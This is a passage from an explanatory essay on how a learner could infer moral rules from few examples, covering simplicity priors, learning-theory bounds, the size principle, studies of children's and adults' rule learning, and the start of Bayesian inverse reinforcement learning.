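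Other vocabularies make more difference. A language might have no word for harm but have the word "matched" for acts in which deceit and harm are both present or both absent. No conjunction in this language is equivalent to "do not harm", so that rule is no longer a candidate, and the probability of "do not deceive" rises to two thirds. Listing permissions instead of prohibitions also changes the result. Six permissions fit the three examples, and the same weighting gives a probability of 0.73 that a white lie is wrong.

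| Form of the learner's rules | Chance that a white lie is wrong | Chance that the open shove is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions in terms of deceit, harm and consent | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same, with one extra word for harming by deceit | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Prohibitions in terms of deceit, "matched" and consent | 0.67 | 0 |
| Permissions in terms of deceit, harm and consent | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A learner needs some grounds for dismissing "matched" as an unnatural word. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that any hypothesis that is short in one encoding is long in another, so its simplicity depends on the encoding. Counting adjustable numbers is no more reliable. The curves sin(αx) have only one, α, yet there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which they can fit any pattern of yes-or-no labels.

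Computer scientists have shown that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of a rule's shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. With enough examples, this difference stops mattering. But a verdict of "wrong" or "permitted" supplies at most one bit, so three verdicts supply at most three. A translator is usually much longer than that, so with so few examples the choice of language can easily outweigh the evidence.

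This dependence can be useful. People have short words for lying, theft and consent, presumably because these distinctions matter to them. A learner that measures a rule's length in ordinary moral vocabulary therefore starts with a good deal of information about human values. However, that information comes from the people who shaped the vocabulary, not from simplicity itself.

### How many examples a small class needs

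A classical theorem gives a preference for simplicity some mathematical support. Suppose the learner considers a finite class H of rules, one of which is correct, and the examples are independent draws from some fixed distribution of cases. A rule's error rate is the chance that it gives the wrong verdict on a new draw from that same distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most ε, provided that

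$$m \geq \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

A rule with an error rate above ε classifies one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it classifies all m correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that any such rule in the class is correct on all m examples is therefore below |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, and the formula gives an m large enough to reduce this bound to δ.

For the 28 rules of the toy problem, an error rate of 10% and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives 64 examples. With 21 features there are about 10 billion conjunctions, but 261 examples are enough because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. If the learner considers every possible rule over those 21 features, it needs about 14.5 million examples, roughly seven times the number of kinds of act. With three examples, the formula gives no guarantee even for the 28 rules,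 because ε comes out at 2.1 and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a related procedure for learners that aren't restricted to one small class of rules. The learner orders its classes from simple to complex, adds a penalty for the complexity of each rule's class to the rule's mistakes on the examples, and picks the rule with the lowest total. It may therefore accept a mistake on the examples to get a simpler rule. Sterkenburg justifies this trade-off by arguing that it is needed to guarantee that performance on the examples indicates performance on new cases. Someone who wants that guarantee has a reason to accept the trade-off even if they don't believe that the truth is simple.

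All of this assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, and Sterkenburg notes that a shift between the two threatens the result. This is a serious limitation for a value learner. As long as deceit and harm occur together, all three shortlisted rules can have an error rate of zero. The error rate is also an average, so if one case in twenty is a white lie, a learner can misjudge every white lie and still have an error rate of 5%. An agent with a goal, like the one that shoves its way to the front of a queue, also changes the distribution as soon as it starts choosing its own cases.

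### Simple classes and simple rules

The formula depends on how many rules the class contains, not on how complex each rule is, so twenty-eight very convoluted rules would also need 64 examples. Sterkenburg and his co-authors Herrmann and Romeijn base their critique on this point. They argue that classical learning theory supports a preference for simple classes of models, while many recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of individual models.

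A 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues prompted the recent explanations. They replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones, and popular neural networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly. The same networks, trained on the correct labels, also did well on new images. A class of models that can fit random labels is not simple in the classical sense, so the classical theorems can't explain this success. Researchers suggested that training tends to find the simplest of the models that fit, where "simplest" might mean the smoothest, the one with the smallest weights or the one with the shortest description.

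Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem connecting any of these properties to good performance on new cases, as the classical theorems do for classes of rules. They think calling the property "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like the familiar Occam's razor. The objection applies to value learning because a learner choosing among all 32 rules that fit acts A, B and C has given up the small class that the theorem requires, and is relying on the simplest rule to be right.

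The best reply comes from Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, who argues that learners don't need to restrict themselves to a small class. They can allow every rule, as long as they prefer some to others. Wilson uses a theorem in which each rule h has a prior weight P(h), fixed before the examples arrive. For right-or-wrong verdicts on n independent examples, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

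$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where R(h) is the rule's true error rate and R̂(h) its error rate on the examples. If the prior favours short descriptions, the bound is tighter for a short rule than for a long one that fits equally well. Researchers have used bounds of this kind to get informative guarantees for models with billions of parameters, by measuring how small a file each trained model compresses to.

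In the toy problem, the weights of the 27 conjunctions that condemn something add up to 8, so "do not deceive" has a prior probability of 1/16. With three examples and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees that the rule's error rate is below about 98%. With 300 examples, the bound is just under 10%.

The theorem holds for any prior, as Wilson notes, so a learner could give most of its weight to one long and peculiar rule. Although this looks like the theorem about single models that the critics said was missing, it doesn't by itself favor short rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue in a footnote that bounds of this type give a strong guarantee only if the rules that fit the data also happen to have high prior weight. Whether short rules will fit depends on the subject matter.

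There is good evidence that simple rules suit image data. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows that a trained model can be used to compress a standard image dataset to well below its original size, which is almost never possible with random labels. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single prior favouring low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, works on a wide variety of problems. However, Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of common networks suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

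Wilson and the critics both seem right: the mathematics covers single rules, but it favours short ones only if short ones tend to be true. Nobody has shown for moral verdicts what Lotfi and colleagues showed for images. The case for giving a value learner a simplicity prior therefore depends on whether human values have a short description.

### Whether human values are simple

De Font-Reaulx thinks that human values are much more predictable than they look. One of his examples is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A learner that stores only a ranking of outcomes might add being vaccinated to a long list of things she likes. If it also stores her reasons, it can explain that she wants to avoid the flu and believes vaccines prevent it. It can then use the same wish to predict that she washes her hands in winter. On this view, a learner could work out the endless list of things people value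 from a fairly short list of basic values and knowledge of how the world works.

Others argue from biology. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay, proposes that evolution routed human motivation through a few narrow channels so that tiny genetic changes could alter behaviour. The essay uses an existing bound on how many demonstrations a learner needs, and estimates that having few dimensions of value instead of many would cut that number by a factor of about 200. A commenter on *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* describes a similar argument that, because the genome is small, whatever generates human values and can't come from the environment would amount to at most tens or hundreds of things, each about as complex as a fuzzy face detector.

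These arguments may well be right about the generators, but they don't show that the values have a short description. A wine critic's score is a single number, but nobody could work out the critic's taste from knowing that. People's values also depend on their upbringing and experience, so a short genetic recipe can have a long and complicated result. Even a relatively short description can be too long to infer from a few examples. A hundred fuzzy face detectors would take many thousands of bits to describe, while three yes-or-no verdicts supply at most three bits.

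The opposing thesis is called "complexity of value". Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that an AI that had to do the right things without further observing humans would need preferences containing a large amount of information, and that an AI with simple preferences would not act acceptably. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* adds that values are fragile, meaning that losing even a small part of them could ruin the outcome. For example, an AI that preserved everything people value except novelty might create a future in which everyone relives one optimal experience forever.

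Yudkowsky makes an exception for systems that can keep learning from people, so the thesis doesn't imply that value learning is hopeless. It is a stronger objection to a learner that stops after a few examples and adopts the shortest rule that fits them. Fragility makes the problem worse, because a short rule can be nearly right and still omit something essential.

Moral philosophers had a version of this dispute long before AI. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, rejected two simple theories, Kant's view that some duties have no exceptions and the view that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. He wrote that it is "more important that our theory fit the facts than that it be simple". His own theory has several basic duties, each of which counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David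 Ross* (2010) lists five: to keep promises, to make up for past wrongs, to return favours, to do good and to avoid harming others. In this theory, lying is wrong partly because it injures people and partly because entering a conversation involves an implicit promise to speak truthfully. A white lie that injures nobody still breaks that promise, although a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

A learner could store Ross's five duties in a few lines, even though he usually counts as an opponent of simplicity. The difficulty is in combining them. Ross offered some rough priorities, such as that avoiding harm is more binding than doing good, but he denied that any principle settles what to do when duties conflict. He compared the final judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is when only some of its qualities are beautiful.

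The two sides may be describing different things. The considerations that matter to people may be few, as de Font-Reaulx suggests, while verdicts on particular cases depend on weights that take a lot of information to specify. If so, a prior that only counts conditions is a poor match for morality. A better prior would penalize a rule heavily for introducing a new kind of consideration, such as the day of the week, and only lightly for weighing familiar considerations against each other. Even with that prior, a learner could infer very little about the weights from three verdicts.

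A learner that watches behaviour also can't use simplicity alone to tell which choices reflect what people want and which reflect their mistakes, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows.

### Fitting principles to intuitions

Scientists also prefer simple curves because measurements contain errors. A curve that passes through every point fits the errors as well as the pattern, so it predicts new points badly. This is called overfitting. Whether this reasoning applies to ethics depends on whether moral intuitions are like measurements.

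Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that moral theorizing is similar enough to fitting a model to data for overfitting to be a danger. An ethicist starts with cases and verdicts on them, then adjusts a theory until it gives those verdicts. Powers's historical example is Kant, who held that everyone must treat all persons as ends in themselves but also accepted that husbands are superior to their wives. The second claim works like an extra parameter that makes the theory agree with the opinions of Kant's time. It also makes the theory's predictions worse, because it could be used to excuse inequality in income and public life.

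Powers sees the same risk in the modern literature on trolley problems. Frances Kamm discusses a case in which a trolley and a tractor are both heading for five people, and turning the trolley would make it hit someone whose body would stop the tractor. A theory that accommodates this case and many like it may end up fitting their peculiarities.

Hanson goes further in *Why health is not special*, concluding that the more error people expect in their moral intuitions, the simpler the principles they should prefer. In the toy problem, for example, suppose each of the five verdicts has an independent chance q of being mistaken. The rule "do not deceive or act without consent" has two conditions and fits all five verdicts. "Do not deceive", "do not harm" and "do not act without consent" have one condition each and fit four. Under the simplicity prior, each of these shorter rules is more probable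 than the two-condition rule once q exceeds one third, and their combined probability is higher than that rule's once q exceeds one seventh.

But each of the three shorter rules implies that a different verdict was the mistake. Under "do not deceive" it is the verdict on the shove, under "do not harm" it is the verdict on the surgery, and under "do not act without consent" it is the verdict on the hoax. The three rules tie again, so expecting errors gives the learner a reason to prefer a simpler rule but doesn't help it choose among them.

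Powers gives simplicity a smaller role than Hanson does. Simplicity can break a tie between two moral theories that are equal in every other relevant respect, but in ethics it is hard to tell which respects are relevant. Ethicists can't check a verdict about trolleys the way a forecaster can check a weather model by looking at the sky. Powers therefore recommends judging theories mainly by cases that a simple recipe can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation, such as choices between harming one person and letting many die. A theory that gives an odd result in the tractor case may not need revision.

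This advice carries a risk for a learner with few examples, because an unusual case can be the most informative one. The hoax with consent is fairly contrived, but without it the learner could not have ruled out "do not harm people without their consent". Powers accepts that some odd cases may matter for other reasons, but the learner still has to work out which ones.

Ross also described moral convictions as data, but he used the comparison to argue against simplification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought people should give up a conviction only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better, and never just to make a theory neater. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, had thought moral theory should systematize and correct common sense.

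Hanson's argument works best if errors are independent, so that a simple rule can average them out, but moral errors often aren't independent. Nye (2015), in *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods*, imagines a slaveholder whose intuitions about when slavery is permissible depend consistently on race. Collecting more of his intuitions would only confirm the pattern, and a simple rule based on race would fit them accurately. Nye suggests asking him directly whether race, which amounts to superficial physical traits and ancestry, should matter in itself. Once he understands the principle, he may find it implausible and begin to doubt the intuitions that supported it.

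Nye concludes that principles must be plausible in their own right, and that a conflict with intuitions about cases is never in itself a reason to reject one. This seems too strong, since the surgery case looks like a good reason to reject "harm outweighs consent". Nye allows that cases can clarify what a principle means, but learning from the surgery case what this principle means seems little different from learning that it is false.

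A principle that the teacher endorses, like a judge's stated reason, can still break a tie when a preference for short rules cannot. If the teacher says that deceit is wrong even when nobody is hurt, only "do not deceive" remains on the shortlist, regardless of how long each rule is in the learner's language.

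## Taking account of how the examples were chosen

When a teacher gives no reason for a verdict, the learner may still know where the example came from. Act A, the lie about the brakes, could come from a prosecutor's file of wrongs, a parent who picked it to make a point, or a list of everything that happened in one town on one day. The verdict is "wrong" in all three cases, but the learner should draw different conclusions from each. So far the learner has used examples only to discard rules that contradict their verdicts. That is right for the town list, but it ignores what the learner could infer from the prosecutor's or parent's choice of example.

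### Weak and strong sampling

In weak sampling, cases turn up for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the teacher then labels them. The lie about the brakes would have been on Tuesday's list whichever rule is true, so every rule that fits the verdict gives the example the same probability. The rules that fit therefore keep their relative probabilities. With the simplicity prior, those are 0.2 for "do not harm by deceiving" and 0.4 each for "do not deceive" and "do not harm". The chance that a white lie is wrong therefore stays at 0.4, however many harmful deceptions the teacher condemns.

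Strong sampling means that the teacher draws the examples from the acts that the true rule condemns. Let |h| be the number of kinds of act that rule h condemns, and suppose each kind is equally likely to come up. If h is the true rule, any particular kind that it condemns has a 1/|h| chance of being drawn. For n independent draws, all condemned by h,

$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

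If h permits any of the examples, their probability under h is zero. According to the size principle, when several rules fit the examples, each new example favours the smaller rules. May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* explains this with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with between six and ten sides, rolls it 12 times, and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but any particular sequence of such rolls is about 460 times as likely on a six-sided die as on a ten-sided one.

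In the toy problem, "do not harm by deceiving" condemns two kinds of act, and the other two rules condemn four each. Suppose for now that C, the borrowed ladder, only helps to eliminate rules. After A and B, the likelihoods are 1/4 for the narrow rule and 1/16 for each broad one. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.5 for the narrow rule and 0.25 for each broad one, so the chance that a white lie is wrong falls to 0.25. If the learner then sees three more wrong acts that all involve both deceit and harm, the probabilities become about 0.89 for the narrow rule and 0.06 for each broad one. If "do not deceive" were the true rule, about half the draws should have been harmless deceptions, so five in a row without one would be unlikely.

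The size principle gives the learner a reason to prefer a narrow rule after two or three examples, which Gold's theorem did not. It can also make a broad rule less probable when the learner has no examples of permitted acts. With only A and B, the simplicity prior made "everything is wrong" the most probable rule, at 4/9. Under strong sampling, the same two examples make it the least probable, at 1/9.

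Examples of permitted acts have the opposite effect if the teacher draws them from everything the rule permits. The narrow rule permits six kinds of act and each broad rule permits four, so the teacher is more likely to draw the ladder under a broad rule. Accounting for this raises the chance that a white lie is wrong from 0.25 to 0.3.

The size principle can't separate "do not deceive" from "do not harm", because they are the same size. It also needs a prior that favours broader rules. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, repeat a warning from Xu and Tenenbaum's earlier work on word learning that if every logically possible rule starts out equally probable, the best rule is always the one that covers only the examples. A learner that gave equal weight to all 32 rules that fit A, B and C would give every unseen act, including the white lie and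 the moved bin, the same probability of being wrong, which would be 0.37 after two harmful deceptions and 0.16 after five. It would gradually conclude that nothing is wrong except the kinds of act it has already seen condemned.

### What people infer from a few violations

People usually think a rule against breaking promises forbids them to break their own but doesn't require them to stop others from breaking theirs. Some psychologists attribute distinctions like this to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed that children could learn these distinctions through the size principle. When adults tell a child off, it is nearly always for something the child did. The wrongs a person commits are a subset of the wrongs a person commits or allows, so the narrow reading is the smaller hypothesis, which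 the size principle favors.

*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes experiments in which participants studied violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every training example had the form "someone did something that caused a bad outcome", participants extended the rule to other acts with similar outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent such an outcome. They extended it to such failures only if the training examples included some.

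This result fits the size principle, but it also fits an innate tendency to read rules as about acts. Partington and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the size of the hypotheses. They told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants from two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. They then showed a video that labelled four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, as breaking a rule. The rule could forbid ribbons for everyone or only for that group. The researchers varied that group's share of the island's population.

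If the group makes up 20% of the island, the rule for everyone covers five times as many people as the rule for the group. Four violations then favour the narrow rule by 625 to 1 (5⁴ to 1). If the group makes up 80%, they favour it by only about 2.4 to 1. The table compares how often participants applied the rule to someone outside the group with the predictions of a Bayesian learner that starts with no preference between the two rules. The researchers also tested 120 children aged five to eight, but only in the 20% and 80% conditions.

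| Group's share of the island | Unbiased learner | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | |

Adults moved in the predicted direction, and about 90% of them applied the rule to another ribbon wearer from the same group, whatever the group's size. Among the children, only the older ones responded to group size in their judgements. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in 24% of usable trials when the violators came from the small group and in 55% when they came from the large one. Five- and six-year-olds did so in 62% and 58%, respectively.

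Both adults and children generalized more broadly than the unbiased learner. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a preference for rules that apply to everyone. Such a preference probably explains some of the gap, but no single strength of preference fits all the adult figures. If the percentages represent a typical participant's confidence, that participant would need to start by favouring the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 in the 20% condition, 10 to 1 in the 50% condition and 2 to 1 in the 80% condition. Some participants may not have thought of the four violators as a random sample of all violators. The same four cases would also arise if an official patrolled only one neighbourhood.

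The ribbons were also chosen to be neutral, so the experiment is good evidence about how people learn arbitrary rules but weaker evidence about how they would generalize from an injury or a lie.

### Evidence from other rules

In the research on acts and omissions, participants often inferred that a rule was about acts after seeing a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused the outcome (Ayars and Nichols, 2017, *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*). The size principle alone can't easily explain this, because if the wider rule covers twice as many cases, one example only doubles the odds in favour of the narrower rule.

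Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most rules they know are about acts, and so expect the next one to be about acts too. They call such a belief about what rules are generally like an "overhypothesis", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If they are right, teaching people different rules should change what they expect, and it did in three studies.

In one study, participants learned either three rules that forbade only producing an outcome or three that also forbade allowing it. Those who learned the wider rules were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing its outcome. In another study, learning three wider rules had more effect than learning one. In the last study, participants who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

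A simple calculation shows why three rules should count for more than one. Suppose a learner has no idea what share of rules are of the wider kind, and considers every share from none to all equally likely. If all k rules it has learned so far are of that kind, the probability that the next one will be is

$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

This is 2/3 after one rule and 4/5 after three. These studies show that experience can create such an expectation, but not that it created the one people already have, since evidence could also change an innate bias.

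Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, build a fuller model of moral learning on a similar idea. The model describes how people trade off the welfare of different individuals, such as a brother and a stranger. Each agent cares about its own welfare and gives some weight to the welfare of others. These weights come from general principles, such as that family matters more than strangers. A "moral theory" is a set of such principles, each with its own weight.

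The learner has to infer the weights from people's choices. It works out which weights would make those choices likely, and uses what it learns in one setting to interpret the others. Suppose a child sees an aunt give up her weekend to help her brother move house. The aunt may value family, or her brother may just have needed the help. If the child also sees a neighbour hire a cousin over a better candidate, and a teacher excuse a pupil who missed school to look after a grandparent, the principle that family matters becomes a better explanation of all three. The child can then predict how people will treat relatives the child has never met. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model, because the learner simultaneously forms beliefs about particular cases and the general pattern behind them.

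This method can supply the outside information that the learner lacked in the case of the three acts. Suppose the same teacher has already condemned reading a diary whose owner never found out, breaking a promise that nobody relied on, and cheating in a game played for nothing. All three rules applied even though nobody was harmed, so by the formula above, the next rule has a probability of 0.8 of also applying without harm. If we leave "do not harm" aside, this gives "do not deceive" a prior of 0.8 and "do not harm by deceiving" a prior of 0.2. After A and B, under strong sampling, the two are equally probable, so a white lie has an even chance of being wrong. If the learner had used only the simplicity prior, that chance would have been one third.

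This works if the teacher's rules resemble one another. Someone could be strict about diaries and relaxed about white lies, and then the evidence would mislead the learner. Simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues show that a learner using their model could get from sparse observations to general principles, but they are not direct evidence that children learn this way.

### What a teacher leaves unsaid

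A prosecutor's file is at best a random sample of wrongs. In pedagogical sampling, by contrast, a teacher who knows the rule chooses the most informative examples available, and the learner interprets them with that in mind. A parent who wanted to teach "do not deceive" with two examples would include a harmless lie, because otherwise the child might think that the harm was what mattered. If both of the parent's examples involve harm, they are stronger evidence against "do not deceive" than they would be in a random sample.

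On this assumption, A, B and C are an odd choice of examples. A teacher of "do not deceive" should have replaced A with a condemned white lie, and a teacher of "do not harm" should have replaced it with the open shove, because condemning either act would rule out the narrow rule, "do not harm by deceiving". A teacher of the narrow rule should have replaced the ladder with a permitted white lie, which would have ruled out both "everything is wrong" and "do not deceive". A careful teacher of any of these three rules would have chosen differently, so the learner should suspect that this teacher took whatever cases were at hand or never thought about white lies.

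Pedagogical sampling may also explain how people fill in what a set of rules leaves out. They could apply the closure principle of natural liberty, which permits any act that no rule forbids, or that of residual prohibition, which forbids any act that no rule permits. Nichols and the philosopher Gerald Gaus predicted in *Unspoken Rules* (2018) that people would choose between these according to the kind of rule they had learned. A teacher would save time by listing the forbidden acts if most acts are permitted, or the permitted acts if most are forbidden. A list of prohibitions therefore suggests that everything else is allowed.

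Their experiments confirmed the prediction. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the main one with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with four barns where the mice have a book of exactly two rules. Half of the participants read that mice were allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice were forbidden to visit those barns. Everyone then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, from 1 to 6. The average was 1.93 for those who had learned permissions and 5.74 for those who had learned prohibitions.

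That is a very large difference for a change in wording, but the story made the inference easy by saying that the book had only two rules, so participants knew the list was complete. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) reported a less even pattern in earlier experiments. In two of the studies, with 114 and 49 participants, people who learned prohibitions reliably inferred that the rest was permitted, but the answers of people who learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. When participants learned one rule of each kind, they leaned towards natural liberty.

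Stegall and colleagues also taught 40 adults two obligations, that mice must visit the red barn and must visit the yellow one. These participants were fairly sure that visiting the green barn wasn't obligatory (an average of 1.32 out of 6), but their average for whether it was permissible was 4.02, not significantly above the middle of the scale. So a learner that sees only what people must do gets a weaker hint about other actions than one that sees what they may or mustn't do.

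Young children are more restrictive. In *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six, children under about five who had learned prohibitions were reluctant to say that a new act was allowed.

The experiments suggest that people treat the choice between listing wrong acts and listing permitted ones as informative, and not only as a technical matter of the learner's language. A designer who gives a system a list of prohibitions may therefore unintentionally tell it that the list is complete.

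People have a partial safeguard against this. *Unspoken Rules* also found that participants were less willing to assume an unlisted act was permitted if it could cause harm. Someone who had learned the rule "do not harm by deceiving" might therefore still hesitate over the open shove, although no rule covers it. The same caution would also make them hesitate over surgery.

Gaus and Nichols go further and recommend natural liberty. They argue that people in an open society constantly meet new circumstances and explore them better if they don't need permission first. This is persuasive for human societies, because people who try something new usually do it on a small scale and their neighbours can object. It is less persuasive for an agent that searches for effective plans among all the actions its rules don't mention.

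### Whether a value learner should copy people

Nichols's work is partly a defence of ordinary moral learning. If children read rules narrowly because the evidence supports a narrow reading, the distinction between doing and allowing isn't just a quirk of human psychology. This might seem to be a reason for a value learner to use the same method.

May questions that step because the child's evidence consists mainly of what parents and society call a violation, which "isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics". A child who grows up where only men may vote, and who infers that the right to vote belongs to men, has reasoned well from the examples and learned the local rule correctly. The size principle makes the learner better at predicting what its teachers condemn, but not at judging whether they condemn the right things.

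*Learning social rules* objects that people who understand a moral rule extend it according to its purpose. Narrow learning makes sense for arbitrary rules and even for laws, but asking what a rule is for may show that it should cover more than the examples did. Loopholes, for instance, are places where a law's wording fails to serve its purpose. If the point of condemning the brake seller was to keep buyers from injury, a seller who says nothing about faulty brakes should also count as doing wrong, even if every example involved a spoken lie. This is good advice when the purpose is clear, but with A and B, preventing injury and protecting trust are both plausible purposes, and choosing between them is the original problem again.

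A better argument for copying people is that teachers are human and choose examples with human learners in mind. Someone who says "don't go in the red barn" expects the listener to conclude, without being told, that the green barn is fine. A learner that interpreted the same words by other conventions would misunderstand them, even if its conventions were rational. So a value learner has good reason to know how people generalize, because it needs to know what its teachers thought they were conveying. This applies only when someone picked the examples to teach with, so the learner can't infer anything from what the Tuesday list leaves out.

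Children keep learning after they infer a rule, and a system that copied only the inference would miss the later learning that corrects it. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants a series of 13 realistic dilemmas. In each one, a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. Participants saw the consequences of each choice before the next dilemma, and over time they moved towards whichever approach had produced better results.

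Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues include two other kinds of correction in their model. In external alignment, learners adopt the values of people they care about. In internal alignment, they adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. For example, someone who thinks little of an outside group and then befriends one of its members might come to value the whole group more. May thinks something like this explains much of the rapid change in American attitudes to gay people. Opinions changed in every age group, and May attributes this more to relatives and friends coming out than to any new lesson about whom the old rules covered.

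A value learner can't simply correct itself in these ways. To learn from consequences, it must already know which consequences are better, which is part of what it is trying to find out. To learn from its attachments, it would need attachments worth trusting. People can recover from starting with a rule that is too narrow partly because they have these other ways to notice the mistake, so how they start is a poor model for a system that lacks them.

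### When the learner misjudges the selection

Suppose the true rule is "do not deceive", and the learner gets its examples from court records of frauds that injured someone. Every example will involve harm as well as deceit, but only because white lies never reach a court.

If the learner treats these records as random draws from everything that is wrong, each new case doubles the odds in favour of "do not harm by deceiving". After ten cases, it gives the true rule a probability of about 0.2%. More data normally corrects a mistaken prior, but here it makes the learner more confident in its mistake. A learner that assumed weak sampling would still give a 0.4 probability that a white lie is wrong.

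The opposite mistake is milder because it doesn't make the learner confident of anything false. If the teacher draws at random from the acts that the rule condemns, but the learner assumes weak sampling, the learner ignores good evidence for the narrow rule. It then stays uncertain about white lies longer than it needs to, and may ask about them or avoid them unnecessarily.

A learner can also allow for being unsure how its examples were chosen. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to be random draws from the acts the true rule condemns or to come from a source that supplies only harmful deceptions, whatever the rule is. In the second case, a long run of harmful deceptions is no evidence about white lies. The table compares this learner with others, including one that assumes strong sampling but knows that, under either broad rule, nine in ten of the wrongs it sees would involve both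 deceit and harm.

| What the learner assumes | White lie wrong, after A and B | After 5 harmful deceptions | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Strong sampling, all kinds of act equally common | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Strong sampling, nine in ten involve both features | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Even chance that the source supplies only harmful deceptions | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

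In the last row, the learner's estimate never drops below one third, however many examples it sees. Even a 10% suspicion about the source would keep the estimate from falling below one seventh. Both explanations predict the harmful deceptions equally well, so more examples of the same kind can't remove the doubt.

The third row shows why counting the kinds of act can mislead. The size principle depends on how likely each example was to come up, which the number of kinds only roughly approximates. If harmless deceptions seldom come up, their absence from five examples is unsurprising, and the learner should stay close to its prior. After 50 examples, even a rare kind of case should have appeared, unless something is filtering it out.

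Learners can misjudge a teacher's silence in the same way. The mice's rule book had exactly two rules, but a teacher who lists two prohibitions may have run out of time or thought a third too obvious to mention. A learner that applies natural liberty to an unfinished list will permit whatever the teacher left out. Obvious wrongs are especially likely to be missing, since few people think to tell an assistant not to push anyone in a queue.

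One verdict on a white lie would correct the learner that trusted the court records, but that learner already assigns a very high probability to white lies being permitted, so it has little reason to request one. The people who assemble the examples can prevent this mistake more easily than the learner can correct it, by recording how they found each case and deliberately including some that involve deceit without harm.

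## Inferring values from behaviour with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

People reveal much of what they value through their behaviour, even when they make no explicit judgements. If someone walks around a flower bed every morning, a learner could guess that they disapprove of trampling flowers. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns numerical scores to states or actions to represent what the agent values. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and finds behaviour that scores well.

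Copying the walker gives a learner no guidance on a street without a flower bed. If the learner knows what the walker cares about, it can work out what the walker would do there. The difficulty is the same as with the three judged acts, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

### From choices to probabilities

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed that the learner keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one. The learner starts with a prior, P(R), over reward functions R, and also needs a likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would act as the observed person did.

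The likelihood depends on Q\*(s, a; R), the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. Later rewards usually count for slightly less than immediate ones. The probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with this value:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b;R)}}$$

The number α measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the person almost always takes the best action. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward function after the observations:

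$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Multiplying the probabilities treats every choice as a separate piece of evidence. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming the person follows a fixed policy and isn't experimenting to find out what works.

The prior can encode knowledge about the subject. It can favour rewards near zero if most situations hardly matter to the person, or rewards that are either very low or very high if the person has a few definite goals. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, because whether a door is locked rarely matters once the player has the treasure.

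### Five walks around a flower bed
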